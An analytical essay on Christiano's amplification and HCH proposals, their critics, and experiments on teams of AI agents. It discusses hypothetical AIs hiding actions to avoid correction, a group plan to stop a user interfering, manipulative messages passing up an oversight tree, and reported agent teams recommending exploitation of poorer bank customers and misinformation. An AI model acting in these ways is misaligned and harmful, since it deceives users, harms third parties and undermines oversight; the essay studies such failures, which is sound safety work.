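Wei Dai's own objection concerns skills that people can't put into words. Someone who translates from French relies on knowledge they can use only when they see a whole sentence. If the system splits the sentence up so that nobody sees all of it, nobody can use that knowledge. Christiano had planned to split such tasks anyway, because small pieces leave less room for a message that manipulates its reader. He accepted that the system might have to look words up in a dictionary.

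In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that being helpful works like translation. To help someone, people form a picture of that person, work out what they probably meant, and weigh the request against other things they care about. People can't explain how they do most of this. An overseer who sees only small pieces of a request would take it too literally, often without noticing that it was ambiguous. The AI could try to learn about people from outside sources, but large pieces of material could manipulate whoever supplies the answers, and small pieces leave out what the AI needs to know.

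Wei Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this an easily avoided failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to keep the user from correcting it. He thought AIs could learn to avoid such behaviour more reliably, because it involves actively working against the user.

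The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Christiano's claim much weaker. As Wei Dai pointed out, an AI with little understanding of people would either refuse everything except the most literal tasks or keep making mistakes like the one with the bank. Christiano hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against the user. He didn't expect it to understand people well at first, but he hoped it would get better at this as it was amplified.

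Wei Dai also asked why this would need people at all. If people handle pieces so small that they act as "human transistors", developers could write the procedure as an ordinary program. Christiano replied that such a program might be far too slow to use, and that amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. He added that even small pieces give people much more freedom than hand-written code does.

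Another participant in the discussion said that overseers who see a lot could be competent but open to manipulation, while those who see very little could be safe but incompetent. Nobody knew whether any amount in between would make them both safe and competent enough. Christiano called Wei Dai's argument "a reasonable but not decisive objection". That seems fair, because Wei Dai gave good reasons to expect the loss of some abilities but didn't show that the remaining ones would be too weak to build on.

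### Harmless questions that add up to a harmful plan

Christiano himself described two ways in which a group could go wrong even if every member was corrigible. The first is selection among the group's ideas and habits. Members copy some and drop others, so those that spread best become common, whether or not they help anybody. Some of these ideas and habits could eventually start to act like agents with their own goals. Christiano thought that methods for making groups more reliable and harder to manipulate would probably deal with this, though he found the subject complicated and confusing.

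In the second, a series of reasonable questions produces a plan that works against the user, though no single member does anything that looks wrong. Suppose the group first asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The description is bound to be slightly wrong, but the group now treats it as final, so a helper who answers the second question has no reason to check anything with the user. The helper might even recommend stopping the user from interfering, because interference would make the outcome worse according to the description.

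When Wei Dai asked what the group should do instead, Christiano suggested that its second question should be what to do given its best guess about the user's values. This wording reminds the helper that the values belong to someone who can still be asked about them. The group needs the same care with trivial requests. It shouldn't ask for the fastest way to make the user toast without also asking about the pros and cons of making it that way.

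A person can't avoid such mistakes just by being sensible. Christiano said the person would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he expected this to require progress in theory. Eric Langlois gave another example in a comment on *Prize for probable problems*. The group asks what an action would lead to and how good that outcome would be, then repeats this for many actions. This amounts to a search that will find any outcome that people wrongly rate highly. Langlois doubted that anyone could write rules that reliably prevent this, and asked why, if someone could, they wouldn't apply the rules to a simpler design with fewer steps.

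This version of Yudkowsky's objection is more specific and harder to answer. It requires only that someone ask a natural question in slightly the wrong way, not that the group face a problem none of its members can understand. A large group asks many questions, so such a mistake is more likely.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have since begun to test whether groups of AI agents behave differently from single ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to settle on one of two words as a shared convention, and groups sometimes chose the word their members had initially disfavoured. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 model, in which one agent at a time saw everyone else's opinion and then stated its own. Conformity could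 lead a group to a different opinion from the one it would otherwise have reached.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) covers 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, in which some agents were instructed to behave safely. Adding more of these agents made the groups behave better in English but worse in Japanese, although the Japanese result appeared with only one of the three models, Llama. All three studies are evidence that a group's behaviour can differ from what one would expect of its members. They are weaker evidence about whether a team given a real job would do harm.

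Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this more directly. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal for a case based on conduct that a US federal agency had alleged to be unlawful. The agents acted as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another. In the other two tasks, a team of AI programmers had to build software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

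A language model graded the proposals for business value and ethics. For ethics, it used a rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The researchers scored the software by running it. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
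|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In one consultancy case, a bank wanted to make more money from its loans, and its data showed that poorer customers and some minorities were the most profitable. A single agent refused to help exploit these customers and proposed fairer products, but a team of agents recommended targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and suggested keeping records that would help the bank defend itself against regulators.

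Refusals explain only part of the difference. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the original seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every refusal. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38.

The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that managers split up the tasks, and any concern they didn't write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical objections, but agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, just did their part. The second is poor coordination. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The colleague approved it, despite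 having written a more balanced method itself.

Armstrong's worry about missing context fits these results better than the Chinese Room does. The agents didn't need unfamiliar mathematics to see the harm, and some did see it, but the team carried on without them.

The results with Opus 4.5 show that splitting up a task doesn't have to make agents behave less ethically. The gap between single agents and teams almost closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, mainly because teams behaved much better, not because every agent had become more cautious. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap didn't shrink. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored as poorly on ethics as teams did. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

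The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. An AI manager also split up the work in this study, whereas in Christiano's proposal a person does that, at least at the top, and could pass the ethical constraints on to every helper. That might prevent the first kind of failure, but the person would have to know in advance which constraints mattered for which subtask. Adding reviewers is less promising, since simple review steps didn't close the gap in these experiments.

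## The case that most hard problems cannot be cut into small pieces

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, ethical concerns tended to disappear when an AI manager split up a task. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who used to work at technology start-ups, thinks people similarly lose important considerations when they divide up hard intellectual work. In 2022 he argued that such losses would ruin HCH, which he called an infinite bureaucracy. The argument was a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, and he said his considered views were usually kinder. Much of his reasoning is in his replies to Wei Dai and others in the comments.

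Wentworth thinks people can use a good division of a problem once someone has found it, but are bad at finding new ones. A scheme that has to divide every problem will therefore eventually reach one that nobody can divide.

### Why good divisions are scarce

Wentworth's argument builds on his earlier essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, where he defines an interface as anything that translates between two ways of structuring the world. He borrows an example from the design writer Don Norman, whose old fridge had one control labelled for the freezer and another for the fresh food. The labels suggested that he could set the two temperatures separately, but the fridge had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other adjusted how much cold air went to each compartment, so turning either one changed both temperatures.

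Suppose two people set this fridge, each responsible for one compartment. Every adjustment by one person upsets the other's compartment, although both want the same result and each task looks simple. They would do better if one controlled the total cooling and the other controlled how it was split between the compartments, but they would have to understand the fridge to think of dividing the work that way.

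Buying petrol has a good interface. The buyer only has to name a type, a quantity, a time and a place, and doesn't need to know how petrol is made. Wentworth counts competitive markets in interchangeable goods, along with assembly lines, as successful divisions of a production problem. Hiring an expert is much harder, because a non-expert often can't tell good work from sloppy work. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve can hire a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth still expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract, even though people have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to close that gap.

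Wentworth thinks organisations show how common such failures are. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* describes a car dealership whose salespeople don't know which cars the marketing department has advertised, because the two departments rarely talk. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer had to find a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg to reach the marines. Wentworth also points out that managers, entrepreneurs and others who solve coordination problems earn a great deal, which suggests that few people can do it well.

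One commenter gave the example of a team of ten engineers, who can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and develop overlapping knowledge. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and someone who knows only about the laser won't think of it. The commenter expected the project to collapse if 100 people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth of the time on it.

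These examples are good evidence that dividing unfamiliar work is difficult, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. High pay for coordinators shows only that there are too few of them, and if an AI learned to coordinate well, developers could copy it.

### One indivisible subproblem

Another commenter objected that companies regularly achieve things no individual could. Wentworth replied that 100 people can do more in a month than one person because they put in 100 times as many hours, but that amplification needs them to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work alone. He also thought that listing problems people can divide misses the point, because the question is whether they can solve alignment without meeting even one subproblem that loses something crucial when divided.

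Dividing every subproblem successfully is hard, even when each division is likely to succeed. Suppose a solution involves 300 subproblems too large for any one worker, and people have a 99 percent chance of finding a good division for each. If the chances are independent, people will divide all 300 successfully only about 5 percent of the time. In practice they could try again after a failure, but only if they noticed it.

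Wentworth doubts that they would. Someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who else can, so hiring more advisers only raises the same problem of whom to trust. Helpers also struggle to fix a badly expressed question, because only the person who asked it knows what they meant.

A third commenter thought that instead of dividing the question, the person at the top could pass it unchanged to many teams that try different approaches and criticise one another, and that HCH could spend more than 99 percent of its effort on such checks. Wentworth answered that the person would still have to know which checks to ask for, and wouldn't learn what the scheme was overlooking by watching it work. The commenter was fairly confident that a hand-picked team, given a couple of weeks and access to HCH, would find the gaps. People often recognise an omission once someone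 points it out, so I think Wentworth goes too far when he concludes that this work can't be delegated. But he is right that the plan depends on a long list of precautions that nobody has written down.

### How persuasive messages reach the top

Christiano had already named selection among a group's ideas as something that could go wrong. Wentworth describes how it could happen in a tree of well-meaning people:

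1. Someone far down the tree ignores their task and answers that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument for why.
2. The person one level up has little time and decides whether to pass the message on. A compelling message gets through more often, whether or not it is true.
3. In an enormous tree, this happens many times. The messages meet on their way up, and people choose between them.
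4. The person at the top sees the winners, which are extremely persuasive because they have beaten a huge number of competitors.

This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it. Wentworth draws on *Unconscious Economics*, an essay about how incentives work even on people who aren't trying to respond to them. If a website pays video makers by the view, those who naturally write sensational titles gain viewers and influence, so the site fills up with sensational titles even if no one changes how they write.

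This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose everyone in a tree asks two others and the tree is 30 levels deep, which puts about a billion people at the bottom. If one in a million of them sends an urgent message, there are about a thousand messages. A message that each reader passes on 99 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance of getting past all 30 readers, while one that each reader passes on half the time has a chance of about one in a billion. A dull but true warning could easily be of the second kind.

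By the same arithmetic, few false messages would spread far through the tree if each reader independently caught half of them. But the readers in HCH are copies of one person, so an argument that fools one of them will probably fool the next. Wentworth adds that people tend to unintentionally leave out evidence against their own answers, and that this helps the answers spread.

He didn't think selection alone would cripple a society of copies of himself, because they would be looking out for it. He wasn't confident, though, and noted that most people probably believe the same about copies of themselves and are probably wrong. He would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments, since experiments can show that a persuasive claim is false.

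### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai thought Wentworth was relying too heavily on existing institutions. The people in them have different interests, even if most are consciously trying to help, whereas copies of one person have the same interests. He argued that economists' explanations of why large firms exist and why monopolies do harm all depend on conflicting interests, and that most of the inefficiency in these models would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

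Real institutions also have to economise on staff, while HCH has unlimited free labour and can add more coordinators if a job needs them. Wei Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH, but he wanted to know why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

Wentworth answered that prices and credit carry information as well as motivating people. Producers can learn from a price how much others need something, which is useful even if everyone has the same goal. Giving people credit for a success shows the group which contributions worked. He had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly weren't competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. As for free labour, he argued that if extra coordinators helped much, institutions would already spend far more of their budgets on them. He still gave Wei Dai's point some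 weight, because very good coordinators are expensive.

A commenter supported him with a story about a shared household early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules, such as putting takeaway food in the oven for 20 minutes. Daniel Filan, who also interviewed Christiano, suggested a tax, and the housemates replaced the rules with it. Each person could do as they liked, then estimated the risk they had taken in "microcovids" (one-in-a-million chances of catching Covid) and paid the house a dollar for each.

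They set the price by working out what an infection would cost each housemate, dividing by a million, and adding up the results. For example, if five people each put the cost at $200,000, the price would be 20 cents for each of them, or a dollar in total. The tax let each person see how much their plans would cost the rest of the house, and saved them from discussing every outing. It wasn't meant to catch cheats, since everyone trusted the others to report honestly.

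Wei Dai accepted that prices can do this, but pointed out that people with conflicting interests would also distort prices. He added that working out costs in detail needn't be a serious problem when labour is free. The household example supports Wentworth's claim that people with similar aims still need ways to share information. It also shows that they can sometimes find a very good way to do so, although it helped that the household could reduce the whole problem to a single number.

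### What economists know about teams with a shared goal

Wei Dai asked for a theory or model that would show the same difficulty in HCH. Economists have studied a similar difficulty since the 1950s in team theory, where everyone has the same goal but different information. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, review this work and conclude that coordination problems remain "even when all agents share a common purpose", because communicating and thinking take time and effort. They also say that economists have developed this work less than the study of conflicting interests.

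One model they describe, by Dessein and Santos, shows how sharing a goal can fail to help. A team has *n* tasks, and each worker handles *t* of them. A worker who discovers something unexpected about a task wants to adapt to it, but the other tasks then have to change to match. Each message about the change gets through with probability *p*, and the sender can't tell whether it did. If φ is the importance of adapting and β is the importance of keeping the tasks consistent, the team does best when the worker makes only this fraction of the adjustment that the discovery calls for:

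φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to a team with ten tasks, when adapting and staying consistent matter equally.

| Workers | Tasks for each worker | Adjustment if half of messages get through | Adjustment if nine in ten get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18% | 53% |
| 2 | 5 | 29% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Ten workers who share the same goals but communicate poorly should therefore ignore most of what each of them learns, while one person doing all ten tasks can use everything. The full model also includes a benefit from specialising, so splitting the work may still be worthwhile.

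Free labour helps if messages fail at random, because workers can repeat them. Sending each message five times would raise the share that get through from 50 to 97 percent, and the ten workers could then make 78 percent of the adjustment. But repetition does little good if the reader lacks the background to understand the message. Wentworth once watched a designer ask an engineer to put something at the top of a web page without moving anything else. They argued for about half an hour before it emerged that the designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down.

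Garicano and Prat also cover models of hierarchies that process information in parallel. These models start with operations that are easy to divide, such as adding numbers or finding the largest one. They explain how to organise workers once people know how to divide a problem, but can't show that people will find a way to divide a new one.

So Wei Dai was wrong to suggest that inefficiency mostly disappears from economic theory once people share a goal. He may still be right about much of the waste in real organisations. In *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024), Wentworth himself suggests that managers hire too many people because having more subordinates raises their status. He isn't very confident in this explanation, but if it is correct, much of what is wrong with large bureaucracies is weak evidence about HCH. Wentworth's small start-ups are better evidence, because status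 and conflicting interests mattered less there.

### What would count as evidence

Wentworth sometimes makes the general claim that amplification needs people to be able to divide the large majority of problems. His claim about a single indivisible subproblem covers only the problems people must solve for alignment. His examples of car dealerships and invasions support the general claim, but they don't identify any part of alignment that people can't divide. An indivisible problem also isn't an obstacle if one copy of the AI can already solve it whole. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world, so the prospects for alignment may depend on how much of it turns out to be mathematical.

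Wentworth has said that he might change his mind if the examples in *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* turned out to be false or extremely unusual. A more direct test would give copies of one worker an unfamiliar problem that a single worker could solve with enough time, along with plenty of labour and a chance to agree on a method beforehand. One commenter stressed the need for prior agreement, because developers who use the same AI throughout have to design the method only once. Wentworth agreed that this was a real advantage over human organisations. If the copies still regularly failed, that would support his view, while regularly finding good ways to divide the problem themselves would support the optimists. Success with a division that the experimenters supplied would show little.

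In Ought's relay experiment, people took short turns at programming problems. It went about as badly as Wentworth expected, but the participants hadn't agreed on a detailed method in advance. Later results with AI agents fit his distinction between finding a way to divide a problem and using one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a task on which automated methods of organising agents failed, while a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

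## Is a large group of brief thinkers equivalent to one person thinking for a long time?

Even if people can divide a hard problem into parts, it isn't obvious that their combined answer should be treated as authoritative. Amplification rests on the reasonable idea that a person's conclusions after long, careful thought are a better guide than their first reaction. Nobody can spend ten years thinking about each training example, so amplification substitutes a very large number of short pieces of work. If these pieces together aren't roughly equivalent to ten years of thought, there is much less reason to train an AI to match the result.

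Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, finds it easiest to think about this in stages, which amount to three separate claims:

- A person who thinks for a very long time reaches good answers.
- HCH, in which everyone thinks only briefly, does as well as that person.
- A model trained by iterated amplification does as well as HCH.

### HCH as a person's considered judgement

Christiano first defined his "considered judgment" about a question as what he would say after working on it for a few days with an oracle that could immediately tell him his considered judgment about any other question. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a person who consults imitations of themselves instead of an oracle. He called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but added that it had plenty of problems.

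One reader wrote HCH with two subscripts, *h* for the person and *t* for the time each copy gets, not counting time spent waiting for replies. Each choice of *h* and *t* therefore defines a different version of HCH, and two versions may give different answers.

Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano describes three versions that developers could build.

| Version | What it produces | Is it as capable as the method behind it? |
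|---|---|---|
| HCHᴾ | Algorithm P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ | Probably not |
| max-HCHᴬ | The answer that learning algorithm A finds when it tries to get the best rating from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ | Probably |
| HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | A market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | Probably not |

The last column gives Christiano's intuitions. None of the three can be more capable than the algorithm or market it relies on.

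HCHᴾ is quite different from P's prediction of HCH. To train HCHᴾ, developers can have a real person use the current system and record what the person says. They can't check a prediction of HCH, because they can't run HCH. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to build.

He also saw a conflict between capability and safety. A cautious person, who might for example refuse to read long arguments from their helpers, makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. He didn't know whether a cautious person could make the system both capable and safe.

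### When the definition has more than one solution

HCH is defined in terms of itself, because the machine answers a question as the person would if the person had the machine. Whether this definition gives a single answer depends on how the person uses the machine. If they always pass the question they were given to the machine and repeat its reply, any answer fits the definition. If the question is yes-or-no and they always give the opposite of the machine's reply, no answer fits. If they ask the machine only easier questions, and answer the easiest ones without it, exactly one answer fits.

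A reader of Christiano's post worried about stranger solutions, such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it as their own answer. If the machine always replies with this message, everyone who consults it passes the message on, so the definition holds. The reader asked whether an approximation of HCH would end up at the right solution. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if chains of questions can go on forever. He said developers would have to work to rule out a bad one, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the good one by itself.

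A limited budget of questions, like the one in Ought's trees, removes the ambiguity because every chain of questions has to end with someone who works alone, but it doesn't stop persuasive messages from spreading up the tree.

Another reader objected that a person who asks the machine only smaller questions will just get the answer they would have reached unaided, but faster. That would be a remarkable success, because amplification requires reaching the same answer in much less time. The dispute is over whether a tree of brief thinkers can do this.

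### Earlier models of ideal reflection

Others had already proposed defining good behaviour by what people would want under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew better. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on the volition of all humankind, meaning "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer. In Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts on these wishes to the extent that most people's would predictably agree.

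Yudkowsky expected some wishes to be hard to extrapolate for three reasons. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. All three should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should protect the cheesecakes that exist but not fill people's lives with more of them. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should stop or call a programmer.

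The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach "indirect normativity", in which developers describe a way of finding out what is good instead of describing the good itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the author would judge it after an idealised process of reflection.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition exact. His version used a particular hypothetical person aided by a computer, and he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. A computer would have needed an extremely long time to work out the value of anything, and it wasn't clear that an AI able to acquire power could reason about such an abstract goal. HCH is more practical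 in this respect, because developers can carry out a small part of it by giving a person a question and a few helpers.

Coherent extrapolated volition and HCH have opposite weaknesses. Yudkowsky's definition includes the wisdom people want from reflection, but he describes the procedure for finding it only as "something complicated". HCH has a definite procedure, but someone has to show that its answers are wise. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, because he didn't want to find out who somebody would become alone in a padded cell. In HCH, however, a person talks only to copies of themselves.

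### Reflection can lead to different places

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether any such procedure can definitively settle what someone should value. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. He can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand, so he may have seen something precious or his thinking may have gone badly wrong.

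On the view Carlsmith is examining, what is valuable for someone is whatever their idealised self would value, so he can't check galaxy Joe's answer against an independent truth, as he could if the question were about arithmetic. He also imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without any false statements or errors in logic. Altruists who haven't read it would call it brainwashing, while the readers it converted would call it insight. The result of reflection therefore depends on whether the person has read the novel. Carlsmith concludes that people can give weight to what their hypothetical selves think, but have to decide for themselves how much.

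The same objection applies to HCH. Two sensible choices of person, time limit or reading material could lead to different conclusions about what matters, and HCH offers no way to tell which is right. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use HCH to decide what a good future looks like. It matters less for questions with factual answers, such as whether a bridge will stand, and for Christiano's short-term aim of keeping people in control until they have worked out more of what they want.

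### Copies in place of years

In a 2021 discussion of Wentworth's example of a business owner who needs a contract, Shah suggested letting the owner think for longer, since after a year of studying the relevant law the owner might do as well as an expert. Wentworth replied that amplification provides more people, not more time for one person. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely and suggested instead that 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner might do as well as an expert. Wentworth then asked where people had got the idea that more people were equivalent to more time for one person, since he saw no reason to expect it.

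Cotra answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. She might have hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of things to check about each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. With enough time, she would check everything herself, but she could instead have each of many clones check one thing about one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the findings for each neighbourhood, and a final group would compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

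Wentworth said this simply assumed that problems can be split up. Cotra accepted that, but said an alignment scheme needs one particular question to be divisible into manageable subquestions, namely how good the AI's proposed action is.

Christiano said that one can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time "if all goes well", but that nobody knows whether it will. He also found it unclear what it means for a human to think for 10,000 years, and regarded HCH as one way to make the phrase precise. HCH isn't guaranteed to stay well-meaning, and Christiano pointed out that a person who really lived for 10,000 years wouldn't be either, though people tend to assume that such a person would stay well-meaning.

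Shah then fell back on a weaker claim, that a large team of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert. Wentworth thought this made more sense. The weaker claim is easier to defend but less appealing than the original, because a team as capable as an expert still might not judge what people should want as well as a thoughtful person would after years of reflection.

### What one long thinker has

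Shah had used a simple model to explain why amplification might eventually reach human level at everything. In the model, he starts with one day to think about a question, and each round doubles his time. He compares himself with Issa, the person he was talking to, who gets only one day. At first Shah does better on questions about Berkeley's culture and worse on questions about Wikipedia's. After 13 doublings he has 8,192 days, or more than 22 years. That is about as long as Issa had lived, so Shah hoped he could by then answer any question as well as Issa.

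The argument is convincing for one person with 8,192 days, because people do learn unfamiliar cultures in 22 years. It is much less convincing for 8,192 copies of Shah, none of whom has spent more than a day on Wikipedia. Shah himself said that the argument for amplification depends on being able to split up the thinking.

A person who thinks for a long time gets better with practice, often in ways that are hard to write down. They can also notice that a discovery in year six contradicts an assumption from year one, or that they have been asking the wrong question. A tree of brief thinkers can notice such a contradiction only if one member recorded the assumption and another compares it with the discovery.

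How much this matters depends on how much a thinker has to keep in mind. Suppose each of a thousand numbered cards names the next card to look at, and a worker has time to follow ten of them. A hundred workers in turn can follow the whole trail, because each only has to pass on the number of the next card. But judging whether a long novel is coherent depends on impressions from hundreds of pages, and nobody knows how to fit those into a note that a newcomer could absorb in a few minutes.

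A reader once asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a tree of people with ten levels could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that it was about as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, provided that messages could contain pointers, and said most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would spend their day doing. Christiano didn't reply. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, while a physics student needs only a few years to learn the same material. So even on his optimistic guess, splitting up the learning would take several hundred thousand times as much labour as leaving it to one person.

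### A Go player that stops improving

Even if a tree matched one person thinking for a long time, it would still have that person's limits. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a neural network that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves the more steps it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. They run the first network for another 200 steps from there, train the second network to reproduce the new result, and so on. This process resembles iterated amplification, and it fails if the original network stops improving after enough steps.

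Suppose the network's rating after *k* steps is 2000 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ). The rating reaches 1268 after 100 steps and 1902 after 300, but never passes 2000. Training gets the network to any given rating faster without raising the limit. Unlike AlphaGo, Yudkowsky's imagined network is never trained on who won, so it can't correct a wrong evaluation of a move once that evaluation has settled.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than "let the human think for arbitrarily long". He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he thought people would eventually settle on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he believed could do nice things. But Christiano's simulated people would have only a day each, because developers couldn't collect enough training examples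 if each example took a month.

The exchange leaves amplification dependent on people's ability to correct themselves by thinking. Such self-correction seems plausible in mathematics, where a person who keeps checking will probably find a mistake in a proof. It is less plausible for a person with a firm prejudice, who may only get better at defending it.

### AI models given more time to think

Developers can easily give an AI model more time to think, though nobody can give a person 10,000 years. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or many copies can work separately and combine their results. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys such methods, leaving out any that change the main model's weights, and reports gains on complex tasks such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

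A long chain of reasoning helps partly because a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a piece of text, which limits how much it can compute at once. What it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can build on earlier steps and solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

More reasoning doesn't always help. An early mistake can ruin the reasoning that follows. Yang and colleagues also note that models trained by reinforcement learning often write far more than they need to. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. For example, Claude models grew more distracted by irrelevant details in simple counting questions as their reasoning got longer.

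The most common way to use many short attempts is to let copies of a model answer the whole question independently and take the most frequent answer. Yang and colleagues point out that this assumes correct answers are more common than wrong ones. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them, each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, and on the other 30 it has a 40 percent chance.

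| Attempts at each question | Expected score after a majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 |
| 5 | 57 |
| 25 | 64 |
| 101 | 69 |

The score can never pass 70, however many copies vote, because more votes only make the wrong answers more likely to win on the other 30 questions. Copies of one person who share a misconception would have the same problem.

Amplification has more in common with Branch-Solve-Merge, in which a model splits a task into parts, works on them in parallel and combines the results. Short, separate pieces of work are also useful for checking. In chain-of-verification, a model drafts an answer and then checks each important fact with a separate question, so that mistakes in the draft influence the checks less. Yang and colleagues find no single best arrangement. They argue that performance depends heavily on how the parts of a problem fit together, as the examples of the cards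 and the novel also suggest.

These results provide little evidence about whether long reflection gives people better values, because researchers score the models on questions with known answers. They are also imperfect evidence about whether HCH could match one person thinking for a long time. Another copy of a model can read the written chain of reasoning and continue it with little loss, whereas much of what a person gains from ten years of thought is never written down. Splitting up long thinking should therefore be easier for AI models than for people, and success with models would support amplification with AI helpers more than it would support HCH.

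## What experiments show about splitting up hard tasks

The earliest experiments on splitting up tasks used people, so they come closest to a small trial of HCH. Later experiments replaced some or all of the people with AI models, and by 2026 teams of AI agents were completing proofs with tens of thousands of parts. How much each result supports amplification depends on who divided the task and whether a machine could check the parts.

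### Ten-minute turns at programming

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran the relay experiment for Ought. Volunteers took ten-minute turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require writing a program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

The first player received only the problem. Each player spent ten minutes writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, then someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work took over both. The chain ended when a player found an answer that the website accepted. Ought let players divide the work however they liked, to see which strategies they would come up with.

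In Ought's relay experiment, 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Most problems got only a short chain of turns, and the average was about seven turns, or 72 minutes. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and Ought expected the relay to be substantially slower, so many problems never got enough time for a fair test.

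The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made good progress, but one line of their program recorded the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and the ten minutes each player had wasn't long enough for that. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001.

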